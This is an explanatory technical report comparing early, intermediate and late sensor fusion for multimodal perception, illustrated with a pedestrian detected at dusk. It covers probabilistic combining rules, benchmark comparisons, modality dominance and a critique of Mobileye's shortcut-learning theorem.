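# Early and late fusion in multimodal perception, and what each means for reliability

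## Three points at which sensor streams can be combined

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate that is more accurate, more complete or more dependable than any single sensor could supply. When the sensors differ in kind, this is called multimodal perception, and each kind of input (camera images, laser range points, radar returns, sound, text) is a modality. Automated vehicles, drones and roadside monitors all rely on it. Early fusion combines the data streams at the start of processing, and late fusion combines them at the end. The choice affects how much a model can learn from the combination, what happens when a sensor breaks, and how easily an engineer can find out what went wrong.

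### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at dusk, and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The car has a camera, a lidar and a radar.

The camera records brightness and colour in a dense grid of pixels, with enough detail to tell a person from a post. A flat image doesn't record depth, so software has to estimate it, and darkness, glare and bad weather degrade the image. The lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with precise distances. It needs no daylight, but few points land on a distant person, and heavy rain or fog disturbs them. The radar uses reflected radio waves to measure range, direction and relative speed in nearly any weather. Its returns are coarse and noisy, though, and a wave that bounces off several surfaces can make an object appear where there is none.

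In *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD*, a thesis on driver assistance and automated driving, Mustajbasic (2026) also points out that the sensors sit at different places on the car, so a lidar beam can pass over a pedestrian who stands in full view of the camera. Different sensors sometimes share a weakness. In *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025) rate both camera and lidar as poor in fog, and only radar as good.

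A perception system can fail to report a pedestrian who is there (a miss) or report one who is not (a ghost). A car that brakes hard for a ghost endangers whoever is behind it. Reducing the evidence that any one detector needs to report an object generally leads to fewer misses but more ghosts.

Researchers usually summarize missed objects and false detections (ghosts) in one figure, mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. The evaluator sorts the boxes by score, works down the list, and counts a box as correct if it matches a labelled object closely enough. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Ghosts lower precision, and misses limit recall. Averaging precision over the range of recall gives the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is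 mAP, on a scale from 0 to 100.

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports results on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with ten object classes. A lidar-only detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 62.8 by day and 35.4 at night, and a camera-only detector had 33.7 and 13.5. The camera's drop is expected. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is unlikely to explain its drop. The more likely reason is that the night recordings contain a different mix of objects and scenes. An mAP score always depends on the data set. It also doesn't reflect the consequences of an error, since missing a pedestrian on the crossing lowers the score about as much as missing one on the far pavement.

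### Where the streams join

Sensor data usually pass through two stages of a neural network. The first, the encoder, turns raw measurements into features, which are arrays of numbers whose values depend on patterns such as an upright outline or a cluster of points at leg height. The second, the head, turns the features into an output. This can be a hard decision, meaning yes or no, or a score, which also gives the strength of the prediction.

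Wei and colleagues write the stages as functions, where E extracts features, H produces an output and G combines the sensor streams. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the camera, lidar and radar data, and Z is the final result. When a sensor has its own function, that function has a subscript. The designs differ only in where G is applied.

- Early fusion, Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂, D₃))), combines raw or lightly processed data before one model interprets them.
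- Intermediate fusion, Z = H(G(E₁(D₁), E₂(D₂), E₃(D₃))), combines features that separate encoders have extracted, before any decision.
- Late fusion, Z = G(H₁(E₁(D₁)), H₂(E₂(D₂)), H₃(E₃(D₃))), combines the decisions or scores of models that have each interpreted their own sensor.

A simple early-fusion design adds the lidar data to the camera image as extra channels. A colour image holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, project the lidar points onto the image and write their depth into a fourth channel. The points cover only some of the pixels, so each empty pixel takes the depth of the nearest point, and a fifth channel records how far away that point is in the image. All five channels go into YOLOv4, a widely used image detector. The network can therefore respond to combinations of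 colour and depth from its first layer onward. For example, a dark coat may hardly differ from the road in brightness, but the depth changes sharply along its outline.

This requires accurate alignment. If the projection is off by a few pixels, part of the pedestrian receives the depth of the wall behind. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026), in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, likewise had to warp and rotate their colour and infrared images to align them before combining them to detect drones. Their detector software accepted three channels, so they replaced blue, which they judged the least useful outdoors, with the thermal image.

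Even with perfect alignment, projecting lidar onto the camera image distorts geometry, because two neighbouring pixels in a depth image can represent points many metres apart. Attaching camera features to lidar points instead discards most of the image. With a 32-beam lidar, less than 5% of the camera features match a point. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion converts both streams to a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map-like layout of the area around the car, and combines them there.

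To place lidar data on the grid, an encoder extracts features in three dimensions and flattens them along the height axis. Camera features are harder to place because an image gives their direction but not their distance. For each one, the network estimates a probability for each of 118 depths, spaced half a metre apart between 1 and 60 metres, and spreads the feature along the camera ray in proportion to those probabilities. Six cameras, each with a 32 by 88 feature map, together produce about two million points per frame. The network pools the points that fall into the same grid cell, then stacks the camera and lidar features cell by cell. Further convolutional layers, which process neighbouring cells together, compensate for small misalignments caused by wrong depth estimates. The detection head then predicts object centres, sizes, headings and speeds from the combined features.

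The camera features would carry strong evidence of the pedestrian but spread it over the cells between, say, 26 and 34 metres. The lidar features would mark one or two of those cells as containing something narrow and upright, and the joined features would support a pedestrian there. The joint network never holds a separate list of pedestrians found by the camera alone. In a shortened training run, the lidar alone reached 57.6 mAP, the camera alone 33.3 and the two together 66.4.

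Late fusion produces such lists. *CLIFE* (Bang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadside system for watching pedestrians and cyclists, which the team installed at 12 intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee. One detector draws boxes in the camera image, and another finds objects in the lidar points. The system projects the lidar objects into the image and pairs each camera box with the nearest lidar object of the same broad category within 100 pixels. A merged pair takes its position from the camera, its velocity from the lidar, and its class from whichever detector had the higher confidence. Unpaired detections stay in the output as camera-only or lidar-only.

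This design also needs alignment, but it tolerates larger errors. After automatic calibration, the projected lidar points were still 16 pixels from the matching camera objects on average. The search radius easily covers that error, which would probably ruin a design that combines the data pixel by pixel.

The combining rule in late fusion can be more complex. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists weighted averaging, picking the most confident detector, suppressing overlapping boxes and hand-written logic. Pang, Morris and Radha (2020), in *CLOCs*, let a small neural network learn the rule. They use unmodified image and lidar detectors and collect the candidate boxes before either detector discards the doubtful ones. For each overlapping pair, the network computes a new score from the degree of overlap, the two original scores and the distance from the lidar. A low-scoring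 lidar candidate for our pedestrian can be kept if a camera box overlaps it closely. This kind of fusion can only remove candidates, so it misses a person who appears in neither detector's list. Pang and colleagues therefore set the detectors' thresholds as low as possible.

### Training and redundancy are separate questions

People often confuse the point where sensor streams are combined with other properties of a system, such as how engineers train it. In joint training, all the sensor branches learn from a shared error signal that passes back through the combining step, so each branch adapts to what the others supply. In separate training, each branch learns its task by itself.

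Two groups each published a design called BEVFusion in May 2022. Both designs join camera and lidar features on a bird's-eye-view grid, but they are trained differently. Liu and colleagues train the whole network end to end. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, first train the camera and lidar streams separately, then train the joined network for nine more passes through the data. Their stated ideal is that neither sensor's model should fail because the other is missing. Networks with the same diagram can therefore be trained quite differently, and a reader needs to know both the diagram and the training to understand how a design will behave.

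Many earlier systems took an intermediate approach and froze the camera encoder, keeping its learned values fixed while the rest of the network trained. When Liu and colleagues tried this on their own design, detection fell only from 66.4 to 66.1 mAP, but the score for mapping the road surface fell by about ten points.

Early fusion uses a single model, which has to be trained as a whole. Late fusion usually trains the detectors separately, which is much of its practical appeal. As Pang and colleagues note, each detector can learn from recordings of its own sensor, and only the combining step needs aligned recordings of the same scene from both sensors. Engineers could also train two detectors and a combining network together on one error signal, and the result would still be late fusion.

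The other property is what each sensor contributes. Complementary sensors each supply part of the information needed, as when a camera supplies an object's class and a lidar its distance, while redundant sensors each supply all of it, so either could do the job alone. A channel is a sensor or group of sensors, with its own software, that produces a complete answer without the others, and redundancy means having more than one channel. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, bases its design on this difference between fusion and redundancy.

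Late fusion makes redundancy possible but does not guarantee it, and sensors can be redundant for one task but not another. In the Chattanooga system, camera and lidar are redundant for detecting pedestrians because each has a detector that can do so. They are not redundant for identifying wheelchair users, because the lidar software has a fixed set of classes that does not include them, so only the camera could identify them. A block diagram with two parallel boxes would not show this difference. Redundant channels may also fail together, as the ratings for camera and lidar in fog suggest.

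### Where the terms come from and how they vary

The vocabulary of fusion is older than the neural networks. In the mid-1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories, which coordinated research among United States military laboratories, set up a subpanel on data fusion. Its JDL model sorted fusion by what a system infers: first individual objects, then situations, then threats, with a further level for managing the process itself. Pedestrian detection belongs to the object level wherever the streams join. The division into data, feature and decision levels, which David Hall and James Llinas set out in their 1997 introduction to the field, instead sorts fusion by where the streams join. In the same year Belur Dasarathy proposed a finer scheme, which classified each fusion step by its input and output. Stacking depth onto an image is then "data in, data out", joining features on a grid is "feature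 in, feature out", and merging boxes is "decision in, decision out". The scheme also has separate categories for mixed steps such as "feature in, decision out".

Later authors kept the short names but used them more loosely. Wang and colleagues compare their five-channel network with a "late fusion" network that only joins camera and lidar features before a shared head and never combines decisions. Authors also classify the same system differently. Bang and colleagues cite MV3D, a 2017 car detector, as early fusion, while Wei and colleagues call it feature-level fusion. Frustum PointNets, from 2018, uses a box from an image detector to select the lidar points that a second network then examines. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) lists it as a classic late method, but Wei and colleagues and Mustajbasic both call it early. Both labels are defensible, because the step that links the sensors combines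 a decision from the camera with nearly raw lidar data. The design is a cascade, so if the camera detector misses a pedestrian, the second network never examines that person's lidar points.

The terms have shifted further in work on large vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use "early fusion" for a single network that learns from both text tokens and image patches from the start of training, and "late fusion" for an image encoder connected to a language model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) follows the same usage and says that most vision-language models use late fusion. But *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses "early fusion" for an encoder connected to a language model,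 which the other two papers call late fusion, and reserves "native fusion" for the single network.

The rest of this report classifies fusion designs by what the combining step receives. Early fusion combines measurements, either raw or lightly processed. Intermediate fusion combines features, at any depth in the network. It includes both BEVFusions, the "late" network of Wang and colleagues, and an image encoder that feeds a language model. Only designs that combine decisions or scores count as late fusion.

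## What is lost when each sensor decides alone

Late fusion merges only the detectors' decisions or scores, so it cannot use anything else the sensors recorded. No fusion rule can extract more information about the scene than those outputs contain, because processing data cannot add information about its source. This is the data-processing inequality. If Y is the true state of the scene, X is the sensor data and U is a decision computed from X alone, then I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; X), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A camera detector that outputs "pedestrian, 40%" may have discarded much of the image. Its training helps it interpret the pixels by providing general knowledge of what pedestrians look like, but all its evidence about this crossing at this moment comes from the camera.

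An ideal early-fusion model is never worse than an ideal late-fusion system, because it receives all the raw data and could, at minimum, run the same separate detectors and merge their outputs by the same rule. Late fusion performs equally well under one condition.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the probability of a pedestrian at a given spot near the crossing is 10% before the car examines any sensor data. At dusk, the camera and lidar detectors each report 40%. If each detector applies a 50% threshold, both output "no" and the combined answer is "no", even though each sensor raised the probability fourfold.

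The prior probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each sensor's reported 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so each sensor has multiplied the odds by 6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the final odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or a probability of 80%. Multiplying the two reported odds and dividing once by the prior odds gives the same answer, since both reports already include the prior.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive this rule for colour and thermal cameras. Let y be the true answer and x₁ and x₂ the data from the two sensors. Bayes' rule gives

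p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₁, x₂ | y) p(y).

Now assume that p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) p(x₂ | y). Each factor p(xᵢ | y) is proportional to p(y | xᵢ) / p(y), so

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) p(y | x₂) / p(y).

With M sensors, the divisor becomes p(y) to the power M − 1. In logarithms, the rule adds the sensors' log-odds and subtracts the prior log-odds M − 1 times.

The assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a pedestrian is there, the camera data don't help predict the lidar data. The two streams can still be strongly correlated overall, because both respond to the pedestrian. If the assumption fails completely and the sensors deliver the same evidence twice, the correct answer stays at 40%, and the rule's 80% is far too confident. Real sensors fall between full conditional independence and complete duplication.

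Late fusion of scores loses nothing if the sensors' readings are conditionally independent and each score is the true probability given everything its sensor recorded. Ordinary calibration, which requires only that scores of 40% turn out right 40% of the time, is a slightly weaker condition. If 10% of spots contain an object, a detector that reported 10% for every spot would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify which spots contain one.

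### Votes and scores

Hard decisions lose much more. Suppose each of two sensors has a miss rate of p and a ghost rate of p, with independent errors. If the car requires both to agree, ghosts fall to p², but misses rise to 2p − p², because either sensor can now cause one. If the car accepts a detection from either sensor, the two rates swap. Their average is p in both cases, the same as with one sensor, so adding the second sensor only trades one kind of error for the other. With p at 15.9%, accepting a detection from either sensor cuts misses to 2.5% and raises ghosts to 29.3%. A designer who fears misses far more than ghosts might accept that trade.

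Suppose each sensor's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 when a pedestrian is present and on −1 when the spot is empty. With a threshold at zero, each sensor misses 15.9% of pedestrians and reports ghosts at 15.9% of empty spots. If the two sensors' noise is independent, the sum of their scores is centred on +2 or −2 but has a standard deviation of only 1.41, so both error rates fall to 7.9%. In this model each score is proportional to the log-odds of the evidence, so no system, early or late, could do better than adding the scores.

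| What the sensors send | How the car combines it | Average of miss and ghost rates |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, yes or no | – | 15.9% |
| Two sensors, yes or no | Both must agree, or either is enough | 15.9% |
| Two sensors, yes or no, with thresholds raised to 0.55 | Either is enough | 11.2% |
| Two sensors, yes or no, marked strong if the score is beyond ±1 | The stronger answer wins, with a coin toss for ties | 9.8% |
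| Two sensors, full scores | Add the scores | 7.9% |
| Three sensors, yes or no | Majority vote | 6.8% |
| Three sensors, full scores | Add the scores | 4.2% |

Two sensors that send their full scores perform almost as well as three that send only votes. Adding one bit to each sensor's vote closes most of the gap between voting and sending full scores.

### Choosing the thresholds and the weights

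The 11.2% in the table comes from an idea in the theory of distributed detection, which engineers developed for military surveillance because sending condensed reports to a central computer took less bandwidth than sending raw radar or sonar data. Tenney and Sandell extended classical detection theory to such networks in 1981, and *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews later work. If the data are conditionally independent, each sensor should compute a likelihood ratio (how much more probable its data are with an object present than without) and compare it with a threshold. But each sensor's best threshold depends on the other's. For example, when either sensor can trigger the brakes, both thresholds should be higher than they would be if each sensor worked alone.

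Finding the best set of thresholds is hard. The equations for the sensors must be solved together and can have several solutions, and identical sensors sometimes do best with different thresholds. The designer must also choose a voting rule. Excluding rules under which an extra yes could change the answer to no still leaves 168 for four sensors and 7,581 for five. When the sensors' data are dependent, the problem is intractable in general. Viswanathan and Varshney nevertheless conclude that, with good processing at the sensors, the loss in performance compared with a central processor can be small.

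Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, solved an easier problem, closer to the one facing an engineer who buys finished detectors. They took the detectors as given and showed that the best way to combine their yes-or-no decisions is a weighted sum. In the form given by *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), a yes from a sensor with miss rate M and ghost rate F adds log((1 − M)/F) to the total, and a no adds log(M/(1 − F)), which is negative for any useful sensor.

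Suppose the camera at dusk misses 40% of pedestrians and has a ghost rate of 5%, while both rates are 10% for the lidar. A detection by the camera multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 12, but a non-detection divides them by only 2.4, because the camera misses so many pedestrians. For the lidar, a detection multiplies the odds by 9 and a non-detection divides them by 9. If the initial probability of a pedestrian is 10%, it becomes 92% when both sensors detect one, 30% when only the lidar does and 13% when only the camera does. The car can slow down at a probability below 50%, because the threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a ghost.

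These weights again assume independent errors. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, from 1992, extends the rule to dependent decisions, but the designer then needs to know how decisions are correlated within every pair and larger group of sensors, both when an object is present and when none is.

### Evidence that exists only in the combination

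Sometimes the answer depends on how the sensor streams relate to each other, and no combining rule can recover it from separate scores. If a delivery truck beside the crossing has a life-size picture of a person on its side, the image shows a person, but the lidar points form a flat panel. Late fusion can handle this case if the panel is plainly flat, because the lidar detector can then rule out a pedestrian by itself.

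When a real person stands close against a truck, a handful of lidar points lie 20 centimetres in front of the panel, but lockers, hinges and handles produce similar points on many trucks. Nothing in the lidar data marks these points as important, so the lidar detector may well output "truck" whether the person is real or painted on the truck. The camera detector outputs "person" in both cases. A model that receives both the lidar and camera data could check whether the raised points fill the person's outline in the camera image.

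In the extreme case, neither sensor is informative alone. Suppose the outline in the image faces left or right, the raised patch in the lidar data also faces left or right, all four combinations are equally common, and a real person is present exactly when the directions match. Each sensor alone leaves the probability of a person at 50%, so both calibrated detectors always output 50%. No rule for combining those outputs can recover the answer, even though the image and lidar data together determine it. The engineer could make each detector output the direction as well, but would have to know beforehand that it mattered. None of the experiments below isolates scenes of this kind, so it is hard to say how often they impair a late-fusion system on the road.

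### Multiplying or averaging

In practice, multiplying scores can let one badly wrong score overwhelm the others. With the same 10% prior, two detectors at 90% and a faulty third at 0.01%, the product rule gives about 40%, while a plain average gives 60%. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) compared such rules in *On Combining Classifiers* and found that the sum rule, which amounts to averaging, outperformed the rest, even though its derivation needs the most restrictive assumptions. Besides conditional independence, it assumes that no sensor moves the probability far from the prior, which is false when a sensor has a clear view of a pedestrian. They attributed the result to the sum rule's lower sensitivity to errors in the estimated probabilities.

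The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean sometimes makes no difference. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved that with two classes and two classifiers, both means always lead to the same decision. In the dusk example, both reject the pedestrian, and dividing by the prior is what changes the answer.

Even in the 1990s, giving one model all the data did not reliably reduce errors. In *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) trained separate classifiers on different feature sets from the same digits. Combining their outputs with the mean, median or product rule gave the best results, and a single classifier trained on all the features made no fewer errors.

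### Late fusion ahead in practice

Chen and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons of the three fusion points. They trained on 7,601 image pairs from KAIST, a public set of street scenes in which a beam splitter aligns the colour and thermal images. All their designs started from the same type of detector, pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday colour photographs. The early design stacked the colour and thermal images into one four-channel input, the intermediate design joined features inside the network, and the late designs merged boxes from separate colour and thermal detectors. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image.

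| Design | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 14.6 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Thermal alone | 24.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Early fusion | 26.3 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Intermediate fusion | 17.6 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| Late fusion, average of scores | 21.5 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Late fusion, higher score kept | 13.3 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Late fusion, product rule | 9.9 | 5.4 | 8.5 |

In daylight, the early-fusion network missed more pedestrians than the colour-only detector, although it also received the colour image. An ideal model would have ignored the thermal channel.

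The table also seems to contradict Kittler and colleagues, since averaging did so badly. The reason is that a classifier scores every input, while a detector often outputs no box for an object it misses. Suppose only the colour detector finds one person, at 85%, and both detectors find another, at 80% and 70%. Averaging gives the second person 75% and ranks them below the first, despite the agreement. The product rule with an even prior gives them 90%.

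Averaging works much better when both models always answer. In *Multimodal EEG-IMU Fusion for Motor Assessment*, Yin, Pulavarthy and Purkayastha (2026) classified ten exercises using one model for brain signals and another for a smartwatch's motion sensor. Separately, the models reached 92.8% and 94.4% accuracy. Averaging their scores raised accuracy to 97.6%, and a small model trained on the scores reached 98.7%. The study had only six participants. It compares ways to merge scores but has no early-fusion baseline, so it doesn't show whether merging scores works better than merging the data.

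On KAIST, the product rule beat Chen and colleagues' early- and intermediate-fusion networks, but those were simple baselines. GAFF, an intermediate-fusion network with a more elaborate design, missed 6.5%, compared with 8.5% for the product rule. The lowest figure, 5.1%, came from applying the product rule to the colour detector, the thermal detector and GAFF. Those three are not independent, since GAFF uses the same images as the other two.

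For cameras and lidar, the largest reported advantage concerns rare objects. The usual nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class, which consists mostly of adults. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) scores 18 classes separately. Its system projects each lidar box into the image and matches it with an overlapping camera box. If the two boxes have different classes, the system keeps the camera's class and the lidar's position. If the classes are the same, it combines their scores with the product rule. It lowers the score of an unmatched lidar box and deletes an unmatched camera box.

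| Design | All 18 classes (mAP) | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (Ma and colleagues) | 57.0 | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| CCF (2026), trained jointly | 47.1 | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues), trained jointly | 45.5 | 75.5 | 12.8 |

On common classes, the late-fusion system barely beat CCF, a jointly trained network. Compared with CMT, another jointly trained network, it scored slightly higher for adults (89.2 to 87.7) and much higher for children (32.1 to 4.7). A child's few lidar points look much like an adult's, so recognizing a child depends heavily on the image.

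Much of that lead came from better training data and stronger image models. Ma and colleagues built their system in steps. The lidar detector alone scored 40.4, and adding a camera detector raised this to 48.1, only one point above CCF. Extra training images raised it to 52.6, calibrating the detectors' scores to 54.9, and the product rule to 57.0. Late fusion made the extra images easy to use, but they would presumably also help a joint network if its designers found a way to feed them in.

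*FOMO-3D* (2026) gives some support to that reading. It describes a detector for rare classes that draws on large pretrained image models and uses a trained network to merge camera and lidar proposals late. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the detector reached 54.6 overall and 27.6 on rare classes. A variant that merged features instead did about as well on nuScenes. On highway scenes, the late design outperformed both alternatives tested. *FOMO-3D* attributes this partly to the late design's greater tolerance of errors in depth estimated from images.

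### Why the ideal joint model does not appear

The data-processing inequality compares the best possible models, but engineers have to train theirs on limited data. A joint network generally needs paired, labelled recordings, which are scarce. By Ma and colleagues' count, nuScenes has 144,000 images with three-dimensional labels for 23 classes, while COCO has 330,000 images with simple boxes for 80 classes. A separate camera detector can learn from both. But *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate branches never exchange features, so a strong sensor cannot help a weak one, whose output can end up as little more than noise in the final decision.

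Misalignment between sensors reduces what a joint model can gain. At 30 metres, an error of one degree in the angle between camera and lidar shifts a pedestrian's lidar points by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. If the two sensors record a twentieth of a second apart, a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 70 centimetres between the readings.

Chen and colleagues also compared designs on FLIR, a set of colour and thermal images that are badly misaligned in space and time. The thermal detector alone had an average precision of 79.2, early fusion 78.8 and intermediate fusion 80.5. Merging the outputs of all three gave 83.8. Only the thermal images had labels, so there was no separate colour detector, and the best combination included the early and intermediate fusion networks. The result supports merging several models' outputs, but it can't be used to rank pure late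 fusion against the other designs.

Late fusion can tolerate misalignment when it matches boxes loosely, as the Chattanooga system does, but Ma and colleagues found their late system more sensitive to misalignment than CMT, a joint system. When they added random rotation errors of four degrees between camera and lidar, the late system's score fell from 57.0 to 51.3, while CMT's fell from 44.4 to 41.1. The late system also deletes unmatched camera boxes, so it misses heavily hidden cars that only the camera detector has found.

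The benchmarks barely test whether the fused probabilities are accurate. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, so a rule that overstates every probability can still score as well as an accurate one if it gets the order right. Ma and colleagues tuned their calibration to improve average precision and say it was not meant to produce accurate probabilities. A car that brakes when the probability of a pedestrian passes a fixed value needs that probability to be accurate, but the product rule can be badly overconfident when the sensors are dependent.

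More data and better alignment would narrow the gap between real joint networks and the ideal one, but might not close it. The KAIST images were well aligned, but the early-fusion network still did worse by day than a detector that used colour alone. This suggests that joint training itself can fail to make good use of a sensor.

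## What a jointly trained model learns from each sensor

After joint training, a network's output can depend mostly on one modality, even though the others carry information that would improve it. This is called modality dominance. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) uses the term modality collapse for the extreme case, in which the network relies on only some of its inputs. Researchers have observed this with many kinds of fusion. It may explain the early-fusion network's poor daytime result on KAIST.

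### How one sensor takes over

Suppose the car's network joins camera and lidar features just before a linear output layer. The layer's output is then the sum of a camera term and a lidar term, as *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) notes for a simple network of this type. The network turns this sum into a probability p that a pedestrian is present.

When a pedestrian is present, the usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a pedestrian, and the correction passed back to both encoders is proportional to 1 − p. At the start of training, p is around 50%, so this factor is about 0.5. If the lidar features soon raise p to 99%, the factor falls to 0.01. The camera encoder then learns from this example about fifty times more slowly, even if its features don't yet distinguish a person from a post, and nothing in the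 loss rewards the network for having a second source of evidence.

A jointly trained network relies most on the sensor it learns fastest, which may not be the most informative one. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, show this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They split the training images into two groups to serve as modalities and paired images of the same class. When one group held 95% of the images and the other 5%, the few images in the small group recurred constantly, so a network could fit them quickly while learning little that applied to new images. The joint network reached 34.0% accuracy on test images, while two networks trained only on the large group, with their outputs averaged, reached 78.5%. When the groups were the same size, the joint network reached 82.5%, compared with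 71.6% for two networks trained on a single group.

Something similar seems to happen with real recordings, such as CREMA-D, a set of video clips in which actors speak with one of six emotions. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) measures dominance by training a small linear classifier on each encoder's features, without letting the classifier affect the encoder. After ordinary joint training on CREMA-D, the classifier for audio was about 27 percentage points more accurate than the one for video. This gap probably doesn't arise because sound is more informative, since when Burenko and Vetrov trained networks on one modality at a time, pairs of video networks reached 62.8% and pairs of audio networks 58.2%. The two studies used different set-ups, but together they suggest that joint training left much of the information in the video unused.

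### Mobileye's shortcut-learning theorem

Mobileye uses this effect to argue for late fusion. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation, call it the shortcut-learning problem and state a theorem about a small artificial model. Every variable in the model is +1 or −1:

- The label y is the true answer, and both values are equally likely.
- The errors r₁, r₂ and r₃ are independent. Each is −1 with a small probability ε and +1 otherwise.
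- The two easy sensors, standing for radar and lidar, report x₁ = y r₁ and x₂ = y r₂. Each gives the right answer except with probability ε.
- The camera supplies three numbers. Two of them, x₄ and x₅, are coin flips, and the third is x₃ = y r₃ x₄ x₅.

Multiplying the camera's three numbers cancels the coin flips and leaves y r₃, so the camera is as accurate as the other sensors. But any one or two of its numbers are useless on their own; for example, x₃x₄ still contains the unknown coin flip x₅. The network therefore gains nothing from the camera until it learns to multiply all three. The truck example in the previous section, where two directions had to match, had the same structure spread across two sensors.

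The theorem compares training a small network for each sensor with training one network on all of them. A majority vote of the separate networks is wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or roughly 3ε². When one network is trained on everything by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, its error stays at ε for a time of order T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone.

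With ε = 1/1000, separate training gives about three errors per million cases, while the joint network stays at 1,000 per million. If the camera network takes a day to train alone, the joint network needs about 1,000 days to get below that rate.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give no derivation, but counting examples makes the result plausible. Radar and lidar agree in 99.8% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong only about once in a million. The joint network quickly learns to rely on them in these cases, which leaves almost no error to learn from. In the remaining 0.2% they disagree, and without the camera the network can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The total error is exactly ε, no better than one sensor alone. The camera can improve the answer in only about one example in 500, so learning to use it takes hundreds of times longer than it would without the other sensors.

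The joint network has the information it needs, and the best possible joint network would also make only three errors per million. The theorem is only about how long training takes to reach that error rate.

### How far the premises hold

The theorem has no known published proof. *Modality Competition* (2022) comes closest. It proves that, for a class of networks that join features before the output, joint training can do worse than training on the best single modality. This supports the general phenomenon but not the T/ε delay.

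The theorem also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If radar and lidar always failed together, they would outvote the camera each time they failed, and the majority vote would be wrong with probability ε, the same as a single sensor.

The long delay depends on the easy sensors being almost perfect. If each were wrong 10% of the time, they would disagree, and the camera would matter, in 18% of examples. The same counting argument then gives a delay of five or six times, not hundreds. Detectors for individual pedestrians are closer to this case, because on KAIST the colour and thermal detectors each missed almost one pedestrian in five. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's example of a small ε is one failure in 1,000 hours of driving, which is a different quantity from the error rate on training examples. Their argument is therefore weak for the early stages of training a detector but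 stronger for the last stage of development, when most remaining failures are rare.

A real camera is also unlikely to be hard to learn in this way. In the model, a network gains nothing from finding two-thirds of the camera's pattern, but in a photograph, an upright edge or a patch of skin colour already makes a pedestrian somewhat more likely, so the network can improve in steps. Adding the camera raised the score of Liu and colleagues' jointly trained BEVFusion by almost nine points, so the lidar can't have blocked all learning from the images. The network's performance still collapses without lidar, so the gain doesn't show that the camera branch could work alone.

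The theorem's most important premise is that all the sensors share a single loss. If engineers keep the joint network but add a second loss that requires the camera branch to predict y by itself, the camera's error signal no longer shrinks when radar and lidar succeed, and the branch can learn in about the time T that it would need alone. The theorem is therefore an argument against training every sensor on one error signal, and designers can avoid doing that without adopting late fusion.

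Shashua is Mobileye's chief executive and Shalev-Schwartz is its chief technology officer. The company sells a design built on the theorem's conclusion, *True Redundancy*, which pairs a camera subsystem with a separate radar and lidar subsystem. Their commercial interest does not make the mathematics wrong, but the artificial model they chose determines the size of the effect.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have made related arguments for a decade. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) presents cases in which a system trained as a whole needs exponentially more examples than one built from separately meaningful parts. A newer essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), models learning from rare events. Common situations in the model have two equally valid answers, so they produce random updates that drown out what the network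 learns from rare situations. A situation that is ten times rarer then needs a hundred times as much training. The model has no separate sensors, so it doesn't supply the missing proof.

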